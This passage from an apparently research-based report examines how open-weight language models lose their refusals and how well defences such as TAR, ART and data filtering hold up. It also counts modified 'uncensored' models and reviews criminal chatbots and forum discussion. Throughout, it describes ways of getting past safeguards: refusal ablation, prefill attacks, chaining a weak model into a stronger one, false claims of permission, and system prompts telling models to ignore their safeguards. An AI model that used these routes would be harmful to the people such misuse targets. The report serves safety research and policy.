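of requests. The real error must have been smaller on BeaverTails, where even the full search against TAR reached only 26%. Struppek and colleagues' second judge and plain-request comparison guard against this problem better.

### Training against ablation

Kuo and colleagues then proposed a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. During training, ART finds the ablation that makes harmful answers most likely, applies it, and adjusts the weights so that harmful answers become less likely even with the ablation in place. A developer can add ART to other defences.

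On a Gemma model with a billion parameters, ART cut the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%. It also cut the success rate of the generic prefill from 20% to 5%, although the method doesn't simulate prefills. When both attacks were combined, the success rate fell from 96% to 67%. These results are consistent with what Qi, Panda and colleagues suggested, that attacks on the prompt and on the weights exploit some of the same weaknesses.

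In Kuo and colleagues' test, adding ART to the ordinary Gemma model raised the share of harmless requests it refused from 0% to 11%, but adding it to a model that already had TAR lowered that share from 13.5% to 5%.

ART alone didn't help against fine-tuning, which succeeded on about 77% of requests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama with or without it. TAR alone lowered that to 50.4%, and TAR with ART lowered it to 43%. Ablation succeeded on 99% of requests with the ordinary model, 83% with TAR, 65% with ART and 67% with both. So a developer who wants protection against both ways of altering the weights needs both defences, and even then an attacker would succeed on well over a third of requests.

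In this last set of tests, ablation of the TAR model succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the earlier table for the same model and requests from the same source. Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a separate batch of requests. With a gap that large, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how well TAR resists ablation.

### Defences that fail when outsiders test them

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had made much stronger claims for the method. The goal was a model that would keep its safeguards under attack but that people could still fine-tune for harmless purposes, such as economics. The main version aimed to suppress knowledge useful for weapons rather than to strengthen refusals. Its developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it could resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

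In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reran three of the original attacks on the TAR model five times each, changing only the random choices made during training. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the same as guessing. For each attack, the best of the five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' published figures were within the range of these repeats, so they seem to have accurately reported attacks that happened to be weak.

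Qi and colleagues found much the same for RepNoise, another defence that tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. RepNoise's developers had always presented the training examples in the same order. When Qi's team shuffled them, some runs made the protected model as harmful as an unprotected one. Standard fine-tuning software and slightly different settings also made attacks on both defences more reliable.

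TAR was meant to withstand fine-tuning, but one of its failures needed no change to the weights. TAR's developers had asked the biology questions without using the model's chat template. When Qi and colleagues added the ordinary template and read the model's full written answers, the first released version scored above 45% instead of 25%. The model still had the knowledge, and a normal conversation was enough to bring it out.

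A second version of TAR fixed this, but it often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as what microbiology is. It scored 4.8% on school-level word problems, down from 74.4% for the model without TAR. It also complied more often with general harmful requests. On one test, the share of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the extra training had weakened some of the original refusals. This defence against people with the weights would therefore have made the model easier to misuse through an app in most subjects.

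Qi and colleagues compare such defences to safes rather than concluding that they are worthless. Testers certify a safe against a stated set of tools for a stated time, such as fifteen minutes. A developer could similarly describe a model as resistant to a certain amount of work by a certain kind of attacker, and then compare that work with the effort that a prompt or a prefill takes.

More recent tests suggest that the resistance is still small. Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They counted only attacks that preserved at least 90% of the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. As in Murphy and colleagues' tests, a judge scored answers from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the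 knowledge and reasoning test from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. In preliminary tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones.

Some defences helped when Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to a short run with few harmful examples. One called Booster, tuned for that situation, cut the judge's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but it did almost nothing against the full attack. Such a defence might stop a company from weakening refusals by accident, but it won't stop somebody determined to make a modified copy.

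### Removing the knowledge instead

Most of these defences leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to block access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main collection. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless documents that the list had flagged.

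The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, and they still knew much less about hazardous biology than the unfiltered model. Defences added after training had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the knowledge back either.

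This attack took little computing, about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra. They expect the text to be harder to get. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, had cost its makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. If they are right, an attacker facing a model trained on filtered data would have to teach it a specialist subject rather than remove a safeguard.

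*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a second study, on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which undoing filtering also took far more computing than undoing safeguards added later. Filtering had a greater effect on the larger models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by making a model unlearn medical text at intervals during pretraining, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text to restore the model's medical knowledge as with filtering alone.

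But a filtered model can still use knowledge that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. So someone who can't easily add the knowledge through training can supply it in the prompt instead.

To counter this, O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, further training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. These models resisted answering even when the prompt included the passage. But circuit breaking alone quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless text. Each defence resisted an attack that the other did not, and the two together also resisted some other attacks better than either alone. No defence they tested resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

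It is debatable how much the supplied passage matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right documents with a search tool could read them without a model. The model helps only if it explains or applies the material better than the person could, and multiple-choice questions don't measure that. The models tested were also weak by current standards, and none had been trained to hold a conversation.

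Filtering suits some harms much better than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found that they weren't consistently harder to fine-tune towards harm. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for general tendencies, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply. A model doesn't need rare knowledge to write an insult or a fraudulent email, so refusals will remain the main safeguard for those uses.

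### Whether prompt resistance gains value as removal gets harder

In the earlier worked example, hardening the prompt routes stopped more people when modified copies were harder to get. To put this generally, let $p$ be the effort that the easiest configuration-level change takes, and $w$ the effort of the easiest way to get a model with altered weights. If the developer raises $p$ to $p'$, the number of people stopped is

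$$N(\min(p, w)) - N(\min(p', w)).$$

The value of prompt resistance is zero when $w$ is no greater than $p$, grows as $w$ rises from $p$ to $p'$, and then stays the same. Prompt resistance therefore becomes more valuable, up to a point, as weight-level removal becomes harder, provided that the routes are separate and people choose the easier one.

If prompt resistance matters more as ablation gets harder, then letting an attacker use a prefill as well as ablation should help more on models that resist ablation better. Kuo and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, although they weren't designed for it. The next table shows how many percentage points the option of a prefill adds to ablation alone on BeaverTails.

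| Model | Ordinary | With SEAM | With TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 30 | 39 | 0 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen, 1 to 2 billion | 0 | 47 | 4 |
| Gemma, 1 billion | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The results for SEAM fit the prediction. On the two smaller Llama models and on Qwen, SEAM held ablation's success rate to 41% or less, and the prefill added more than it had on the ordinary model. On the largest Llama and on Gemma, ablation still succeeded at least 73% of the time and the prefill added nothing. The pattern is clearest on Qwen with SEAM, where ablation alone succeeded on 16% of requests, a generic prefill alone on 34%, and the two together on 63%. An attacker there would do better to start with the prefill, and a developer who tested only ablation would miss the larger weakness.

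TAR is only an apparent exception. It made ablation harder on every model and the prefill still added almost nothing, but TAR had also made the models resist prefills, which succeeded on no more than 9% of requests. In the formula, it had raised both $p$ and $w$. A developer would want that if it didn't reduce the models' ability so much.

This evidence is thin because it comes from small models, one set of requests and a single generic prefill. A tailored prefill might add more in every case. (Kuo and colleagues also report a second set of figures for the smallest Llama with SEAM, in which the prefill adds even more.) The test also doesn't check whether altering the weights destroys a model's resistance to prefills along with its refusals. If it does, that resistance protects only the original file, which would weaken the argument. With ART, Gemma resisted the combined attack better than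 before, which is mildly encouraging, but it still complied with 67% of requests.

The combined attacks also show a limit of the formula, which assumes that people pick one route. With SEAM on the 3-billion-parameter Llama, a prefill succeeded on 20% of requests and ablation on 41%, but the two together succeeded on 80%. Two partial defences can seem reasonably effective when tested separately but give little protection against somebody who uses both attacks.

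A defender of the weakest-link view can accept all this and reply that $w$ isn't rising. Hossain and colleagues' results support that reply for refusals, since someone with the weights could overcome them in every model tested. Prompt resistance then matters mainly where people can't yet get or run a modified copy. The reply is weaker for specialist knowledge, where filtering has made the weights much harder to exploit. There, a supplied document is a more worrying configuration-level change than a prefilled answer, and few of the defences against prefills have been tested against supplied documents.

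## Counts of modified models and how people obtain them

Most people will never try to remove a model's refusals themselves. If someone else has published a modified copy, they only need to know how to find it and run it.

### Who makes the copies

The most detailed count so far is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by 10a Labs, an AI security company. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, that suggest a model has had its refusals removed, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. The search produced 17,727 repositories, the pages where people share a model's files. GPT-5 then sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

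That left 12,360 repositories, dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held original modified models, whose publishers had deliberately removed the refusals. Another 8,164 held versions of such models compressed to fit on ordinary computers. The rest were 547 blends of several models and 178 collections of harmful training examples. No human checked GPT-5's classifications, and 10a Labs didn't measure their error rate, so the figures are approximate.

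The people who make modified models and the people who compress them are mostly different. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 makers, 61% of whom had published only one modified model, and at least 1,011 republishers. Only 24% of the makers also republished. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions, and some republishers run partly automated services that take requests. A person at home can use both groups' work without contacting either.

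Until late 2025, making a modified model took some knowledge of how language models work inside. Then a free tool let people perform ablation with a single command. NPR reported in May 2026 that the process can take as little as a few minutes (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, published by WXXI News). According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers rose from about 640 to 1,055.

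The tool accounts for only part of this growth. It produced about 54% of the new originals in early 2026. If that share held throughout, people using other methods made roughly 150 a month, well above the earlier average. But 10a Labs found no sign of the method used for about a fifth of all originals, so the tool's true share may be higher.

Modified copies also appear sooner now. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a Spanish-language summary of Tech Against Terrorism's full benchmark, reports that an ablated version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear in 2024 and now takes less than three. Volkov's 20 days for a Llama 3 model fits the earlier figure. The period in which prompt resistance stops the most people has therefore shrunk to about an eighth of what it was. Such an average excludes models that nobody has altered, though, and the first copy may be too large for most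 home computers until somebody compresses it.

### Applications grew before the tool arrived

10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications built on modified models. From 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 that use such a model, recommend one or choose one by default. People published about 30 of these a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

The growth began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before the automated tool existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to a maturing catalogue of ready-made models, with software that downloads and starts a model in one step. User instructions for 43% of the applications mention this catalogue, while those for 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use one family of modified models that the catalogue offers by default. Another maker's 192 original models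 have about 1,800 compressed versions, but only 109 applications use that maker's models.

The timing alone is weak evidence, because open-weight models also improved during 2025 and programmers got better AI help with writing applications. Applications built on unmodified models may have grown just as fast, but 10a Labs doesn't make that comparison. The difference between the two makers is harder to explain by those improvements, because both were active in the same market and the one with fewer obstacles to installation got far more use.

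This finding matters more for the dispute over prompt resistance than the number of copies does. A thousand extra modified models make little difference to a person who needs one, but easier installation reduces the effort for everybody. The finding also suggests that small differences in effort change how many people use a model, an assumption that those who value prompt resistance rely on. Their opponents can reply that installing a modified copy has been getting easier. Both points seem right, and they probably apply even more to novices than to the programmers who wrote these applications.

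GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malicious software or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots are the largest group, at 37%, followed by security tools and document-processing programs at 16% each.

The 25% is a rough estimate. For *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study that ended in mid-2025, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) had two security professionals read through GitHub projects by hand. They found 229 applications built on models without safeguards and judged only 14 (about 6%) malicious, all for sexual role-play or stories. They thought most of the others had benign purposes. The two studies cover different periods and use different search terms and definitions, so the share of malicious applications may not have risen.

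Few of these applications seem to be popular. The 1,643 have about 11,600 GitHub stars (bookmarks added by other users), an average of seven each. 10a Labs notes that the hacking tools get their malicious purpose from prompts, connected software and the interface, and that their makers don't alter the model any further. People who build such tools therefore combine the two routes by adding their own instructions to a model whose weights someone else has altered.

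### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues also counted the models themselves. They used 1,218 models known to lack safeguards and 1,218 known to have them to train a program to recognise others from their descriptions and from the models and data they came from. They then ran it on 17,104 text models from Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025) scraped repositories from the same site for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. NPR gave the number of ablated models that Hugging Face listed, and Stokel-Walker's article for Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), gave the number that carried any of three tags.

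| Count | What it includes | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Text models without working safeguards, including some that never had any | July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Repositories examined in a study of safety-modified models | 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Modified models, compressed versions, blends and harmful training data | March 2026 | 12,360 |
| NPR | Models listed as ablated | May 2026 | over 6,000 |
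| Stokel-Walker | Models with a tag for ablation, for lack of censorship or for the automated tool | July 2026 | over 6,500 |

The two largest totals, 11,598 and 12,360, are close partly by luck. Lin and colleagues include ordinary models from 2022 that had no refusal training to remove, while 10a Labs counts only deliberate removal since 2024. Compressed versions make up most of both totals, which fall to about 2,950 and 4,200 without them. Counts based on tags are lower because they miss any model whose publisher used other words.

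NPR's figure shows the clearest growth, since Hugging Face listed only about 600 ablated models in 2024. NPR also cites NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, which found that ablated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered in other ways. In mid-2025, Lin and colleagues attributed 548 models to ablation and 1,620 to training or fine-tuning, so ablation has apparently overtaken fine-tuning since then.

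Even the highest total, 12,360 repositories, is only about 0.4% of the models on Hugging Face. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). That small share matters little to someone looking for a modified copy, because they can search by name.

### Downloads are not people

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in all. The ten most popular models account for 85 million of these downloads, and at least seven of the ten are official releases from the French company Mistral or the research group EleutherAI, which people use as a starting point for all kinds of work. The total is therefore not a good measure of demand for models without refusals. Without the top ten, the average falls to about 8,100. Most of the models have well below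 that number, and fewer than 8% have more than 10,000 downloads.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests and bots. One busy testing system can therefore add thousands of downloads, while a company that saves a model to its own machines and serves it to many customers may count only once. The report covers about 1,500 mainstream models rather than modified copies, but Hugging Face counts downloads of both in the same way.

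One case in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* shows how large the second error can be. A sexual role-play service ran on modified copies with names that hid where they came from. It had more than 14,000 active users, none of whom needed to download anything. At least 183 of them said they had paid for a subscription.

Lin and colleagues found 52 web services of this kind. They examined 853 services that advertised uncensored AI but could identify the models behind only 65, so there were probably more. Of the 52, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories. Some offered more than one of these. About seven in ten also let users choose a closed model or one with its safeguards intact.

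The researchers also searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved models without safeguards. Twenty advertised finished applications, mostly for sexual role-play, malicious code or hacking. In the other twelve, experienced members explained how to build a free alternative to the criminal chatbots on sale, and some shared scripts. So even among criminals, a few people do the technical work and share it with others. The number of listings is small, and we can't tell from a listing whether anyone committed a crime with the model.

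### Paying for access

People without a suitable computer can pay to use a modified model on someone else's. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that a Californian startup launched a modified version of a recent open-weight model from Z.ai at the end of August 2026. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) adds that the startup sells access to the model but doesn't offer the altered weights for download.

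SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch story, says customers can use the model through a web browser and the company has not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company says it wants to help security teams imitate attackers, and some security firms find such models useful for that. It also offers filters that customers can set up themselves, but those with bad intentions have no reason to.

Paid access existed before this launch. 10a Labs describes a company that had paid a well-known maker to remove the refusals from a mid-sized model and sold access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens (roughly 750,000 words). Hobbyists then published 73 compressed versions of the commissioned model. The August launch differed because a startup offered a capable new model soon after the model's release.

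Paid access to modified copies weakens the case for prompt resistance in the largest models. That case assumed that people who can't run these models at home had no modified copy to use. Using a paid copy also takes less knowledge than using a prefill. However, it costs money, and the company that runs it could restore the usual protections of a hosted service, by choice or because a law required it. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes legal obligations that would extend to companies running models for others.

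### Taking copies down

Hugging Face has rules it could use against modified copies. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which records the rules in force in August 2026, the platform prohibits malicious models and can remove content or disable access to it. It is less clear whether a model that merely never refuses is malicious, since people use such models for fiction and security research as well as for crime. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, call this one of the trickiest problems online platforms have faced, because a model both contains material and works as an open-ended tool.

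As far as outsiders can tell, Hugging Face has removed few modified copies for lacking safeguards. Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that it had taken down one model whose publisher marketed it for cyberattacks, while many others remained. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the platform acted only when users complained. It had put an adult-content label, which only warns visitors, on 16.5% of the models they identified.

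More active moderation looks possible. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds applications on Hugging Face that can make sexualised images of people without their consent. Lin and colleagues say each text model takes at least ten minutes to install, so testing 3 million would take a single machine at least 57 years. Testing only the 12,360 that 10a Labs had already selected would take about 86 days, and several machines could share the work.

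Removing a model often leaves copies elsewhere. Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed versions, usually under other people's accounts. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the models they studied on at least one of five other platforms. In 2025, after another site banned models for making sexual images of real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

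10a Labs suggests that action against the biggest republishers would do more than action against makers. One of the top three accounts, with 936 compressed versions, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the count, although 10a Labs says that copies persist elsewhere. Removing half of all copies would do little to deter someone who needs only one if the other half is just as easy to find. Acting against republishers would also affect legitimate models, because modified models make up only 6% of another leading republisher's output and the rest is ordinary conversion work.

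Copying is also more uneven than the 2.4 average suggests. The maker with 192 originals has more than nine compressed versions per original, while all other makers together have fewer than two. A takedown might therefore work on an obscure model that nobody has compressed, but the popular models, which most people would want, are the hardest to remove.

The tools for making modified copies are even harder to suppress. GitHub allows code with potential for misuse if the code has educational value and benefits security work overall, according to the law firm Akerman's account of a *Financial Times* investigation. The developer of the automated removal tool told NPR that he is working to keep it available even if platforms start taking down ablated models.

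A configuration-level change such as a prefill leaves much less to take down than a modified copy does. A prefill may be a single sentence that anyone can remember, post or reinvent, so no platform could remove it. But hosts can block prefills and developers can train against them without anyone else's cooperation, whereas reducing the supply of modified copies takes continuous work by several platforms, some in other countries, and begins only after the model is released. Developers therefore have more control over the prompt routes, even if modified copies affect the released model's safety more.

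### What still separates the two routes

For somebody who runs models at home, using a modified copy now takes about as much skill as using the original, because they install the same software and download a different file. The copy is then easier to use, since they can ask plainly instead of learning where to put a prefill. Someone who uses models only through an app still has to install software for the first time or find a service that runs a copy. 10a Labs found 110 applications that mention the messaging service Telegram, mostly as bots, and anyone who comes across such a bot doesn't have to do either.

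Hardware still limits which copies people can run. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on laptops and home graphics cards, make up 41% of the repositories that 10a Labs identified. Lambert and Brand found a similar preference among ordinary open-weight models, where those with fewer than 10 billion parameters receive about 75% of downloads. A home user who switches from a hosted service to a modified copy may therefore end up with a much smaller model. The resulting loss of capability can matter more than any damage from removing the refusals, especially for difficult technical work.

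Published copies are also less reliable than laboratory ones. Lin and colleagues put 55 harmful requests to 84 of the models they had identified, and the models answered without a stock refusal phrase 69% of the time on average, compared with 23% for models with their safeguards in place. Volkov reported success rates of at least 98% for ablated Llama 3 models on some of the most dangerous requests. The tests differ, and a search for stock phrases counts an answer that opens with a warning as a refusal, but some publishers probably removed the safeguards poorly. A person may therefore have to try several copies, which takes longer than running the "single command". Compression doesn't seem to restore refusals, since compressed versions complied about as often as the models they came from.

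Running files from strangers is also risky. A researcher scanned more than 3 million repositories and found malicious software in five models advertised as uncensored, according to a story from the Japanese site Gigazine reposted by HeadTopics. Some of it stole saved passwords and recorded what people typed. Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code and shows the results before a download, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from the Australian online safety regulator. Five models out of thousands is a low rate, but inexperienced users are the least likely to notice a malicious one.

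Finally, people have to know that modified copies exist. None of these studies asked the public, so the share of potential misusers who have heard of them is unknown. The knowledge does spread by word of mouth. NPR reports that a user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another member recommended the automated removal tool.

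## What offenders and server operators have been seen to use

Download counts don't show what people do with a model, so a few groups of researchers have looked for direct signs of use by scanning open servers, buying criminal chatbots and reading cybercrime forums. They mostly found people changing prompts and system prompts, or simply asking a mainstream model, and found altered weights much less often. Part of the difference may be that misuse of a downloaded model is harder to detect, because it usually doesn't leave records as misuse of a hosted service does.

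### Servers left open to the internet

Ollama is an open-source program for running open-weight models. By default it takes requests only from the machine it runs on, but an operator can open it to the whole internet, deliberately or by mistake. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, researchers from SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such servers over 293 days. They found 175,108 in 130 countries, and at least 201 of them used standard system prompts that remove the model's safeguards. The share is

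$$\frac{201}{175{,}108} \approx 0.11\%,$$

or about one server in 870. Many of the servers were short-lived, and 36% appeared in only one observation. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Even if all 201 belonged to that core, they would make up only 0.9% of it.

The true share of exposed servers with such prompts must be higher. The scan captured a system prompt only if it appeared in the server's responses, and the count covers standard wordings, so it probably leaves out prompts that operators wrote themselves. For example, if one server in ten revealed its prompt and the rest used such prompts at the same rate, the share would be a little over 1%.

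We can infer much less about private servers. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to keep Ollama closed to outsiders, which would make hostile system prompts more common on private machines than on exposed ones. But millions of people run models at home for ordinary purposes and never change the system prompt. The scan doesn't show which effect is larger.

The scan also doesn't show whether operators prefer to remove safeguards with a system prompt or to run a modified copy of a model. SentinelLABS ranked the model families it found, with Llama first, but didn't publish a count of modified copies, and an operator who runs one doesn't need a system prompt that removes safeguards. Some of the 201 operators may only have wanted uncensored fiction. Other operators' prompts may not have worked, since hostile system prompts often fail in experiments.

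An exposed server also lets strangers use a model, including people who couldn't run one themselves. The Hacker News reports that the company Pillar Security uncovered an operation that scans for unprotected model servers, checks the quality of their answers and resells access at a discount, while the servers' owners pay for the electricity.

### The criminal chatbots of 2023

The most detailed study of criminal chatbots covers the first year after ChatGPT's release. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums and identified 14 services that sold help with malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They obtained nine of these by paying or by asking for a free sample. They also found 198 free projects of the same kind on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people build their own chatbots.

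Lin and colleagues worked out which model each chatbot used from its source code, network traffic, hosting page or writing style.

| What the chatbot relied on | Services for sale (9) | Free projects (198) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt for a mainstream model | 4 | at least 195 |
| OpenAI or other closed model, no jailbreak found | 4 | at most 1 |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | 1 | 2 |

The study lists EscapeGPT, one of the four jailbreak services, as using an uncensored model, but its detailed analysis traces the service to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak. The table follows that analysis.

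Four of the nine services used no jailbreak. Three of these ran on older OpenAI models that answered harmful requests without one, and their sellers had simply renamed the models. The fourth was the only one of the nine to use a modified open-weight model, a version of Llama 2 advertised as uncensored.

The figure for the free projects is less informative than it looks because people create a chatbot on Poe or FlowGPT by writing a prompt for one of the models on offer, so a search of those sites will turn up prompts. The nine services are better evidence because their sellers could have used any model, but there are only nine. Five other services remain unexamined, and three of their sellers took payment but never provided access.

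Sellers in 2023 had good reason to prefer hosted models, because the older OpenAI models wrote better malicious code and phishing material than the two open-weight models Lin and colleagues compared them with. Open-weight models are much better now, so that reason has weakened.

OpenAI withdrew the older models in January 2024, and the three services that depended on them stopped working. The service built on modified Llama 2 was still running that March, as were three of the jailbreak services. A provider can shut down a service that relies on its hosted model by retiring or restricting the model, but nobody can do this to a seller who holds the weights.

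The counts describe the choices of sellers, who are not typical offenders. Their customers only typed requests, whichever method the seller had used. On FlowGPT, the malicious projects averaged about 10,600 uses, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects. A few people may account for many of these uses.

Payments suggest more modest demand. Two cryptocurrency addresses linked to WormGPT, the most famous criminal chatbot of 2023, received $28,325 in 84 transactions between 20 July and 12 September. Unless customers also paid in other ways, WormGPT had at most 84 paying customers in that period.

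### WormGPT and its successors

The original WormGPT, which closed in August 2023, probably neither bypassed nor removed a model's safety training. According to Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. GPT-J never had refusal training. Some forum members believed instead that WormGPT passed requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached.

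Other sellers then took over the name. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two later versions through Telegram and got both to output their system prompts. The version advertised in February 2025 sent requests to Grok through xAI's own service, with a system prompt telling it to ignore its safeguards. The version from October 2024, whose Telegram channel had about 7,500 members, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. It also had a hostile system prompt, and Simonovich thinks its makers had probably fine-tuned it on criminal material too.

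He saw the text of the system prompts, so his evidence for them is strong. The evidence for fine-tuning is weak, because a model's account of its own design can be wrong and everything he reports can be explained without fine-tuning. In an interview with The Record, he attributed the behaviour of both versions to their system prompts.

If he is right, the Mixtral version is a clear case of someone changing an open-weight model's configuration when they could have removed the safety training from its weights. By October 2024, ablation was public and cheap, and thousands of modified copies already existed. The seller may have found a system prompt good enough. If Mixtral had resisted that prompt, the seller would have had to switch methods, but this might have taken only an afternoon, since they could have downloaded a modified copy.

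Later accounts of the market come mainly from security companies and are less precise. Rapid7 reports that by early 2026 most criminal AI services relied on jailbreaks, repackaged commercial services or fine-tuned open-weight models. ReliaQuest describes offenders manipulating mainstream models or moving to uncensored open-weight ones instead of building their own. Neither gives the share of services that took each route, so the best count is still that of the nine services from 2023, now three years old.

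### What people discuss on cybercrime forums

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) analysed 163 conversations on 21 forums from the first seven months of 2025. Criminal use of legal AI products was the most common theme, at 24.4% of everything they coded, and jailbreaks made up about half of that. Discussion of particular criminal AI tools accounted for another 16.4%.

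ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legal products, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Llama in six and Mistral in five. Open-weight models clearly interest offenders, but DeepSeek also has a hosted service, so a mention of it doesn't mean anybody downloaded the weights.

Forum members who favoured open-weight models valued their privacy and looser restrictions. Some warned others that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the police. The main complaint about open-weight models was their quality, and one member claimed that a home computer would never deliver even 1% of what a commercial model could. Cisco's security research arm, Talos, likewise says that the computing power uncensored models need limits their usefulness to criminals. It says many criminals turn to jailbreaks for this reason and because scams are common among chatbot sellers.

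In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 forum threads on AI from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by computer and analysed 3,203 closely. They later added threads up to July 2026. Talk of chatbots built for crime declined from early 2024, and discussion of jailbreaks for mainstream models largely replaced it.

After late 2024, members complained that new jailbreaks had become hard to find and worked for only a few days or a week before the provider blocked them. The discussion then moved to well-established jailbreaks for open-weight models running offline, which no provider can update. Members found these models slower and much less useful than the commercial ones.

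This last development bears on whether prompt resistance matters, because these people were sharing prompts even though they had the weights on their own machines and could have replaced the model with a modified copy. Perhaps they didn't know about modified copies, or perhaps a prompt that someone had already posted was the quickest thing to try. Hughes and colleagues don't report how many people did this or how many used modified copies. Still, at least some offenders use prompts, a route that would be redundant on the weakest-link view.

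Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on hosted models have slowed criminal use by novices, even though people can often get around them. They also found that novices gained little from AI in general. Novices did better with ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums, because they couldn't spot the mistakes in a model's code or tell it how to fix them. Experienced programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks that no model would refuse.

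For this group, refusal is often not the main obstacle. A novice who gets past it, whether by changing the prompt or using a modified copy, may still end up with code that doesn't work. In hacking, this limits both how much harm prompt resistance can prevent and how dangerous modified copies are.

### Individual cases

A few of the forum posts give enough detail to show how the member got a model to help. In early 2025, one member described using DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model to help disguise a known malicious program from antivirus software. The request asked only for a piece of encryption code and looked harmless on its own, so it needed no jailbreak, and neither resistance to prefills nor tamper-resistant training would have prevented it. Another member replied that if future malware was like this, it would be easy to defend against.

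Dupont and colleagues quote a forum member who posted that DeepSeek would write attack code for a user who claimed to have the target company's written permission. This is about the simplest way to reword a prompt. Nobody checked the forum member's claim, but it is consistent with the terrorism pilot benchmark, in which citing research as the reason for a request more than doubled the rate of compliance.

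One post from spring 2026 describes what amounts to a prefill, in which a less resistant model begins the answer and a stronger one that would have refused continues it. According to the post, this worked for most requests. Both models were closed and hosted, so the poster couldn't alter their weights. The post suggests that the principle behind prefill has reached ordinary forum users in at least one form.

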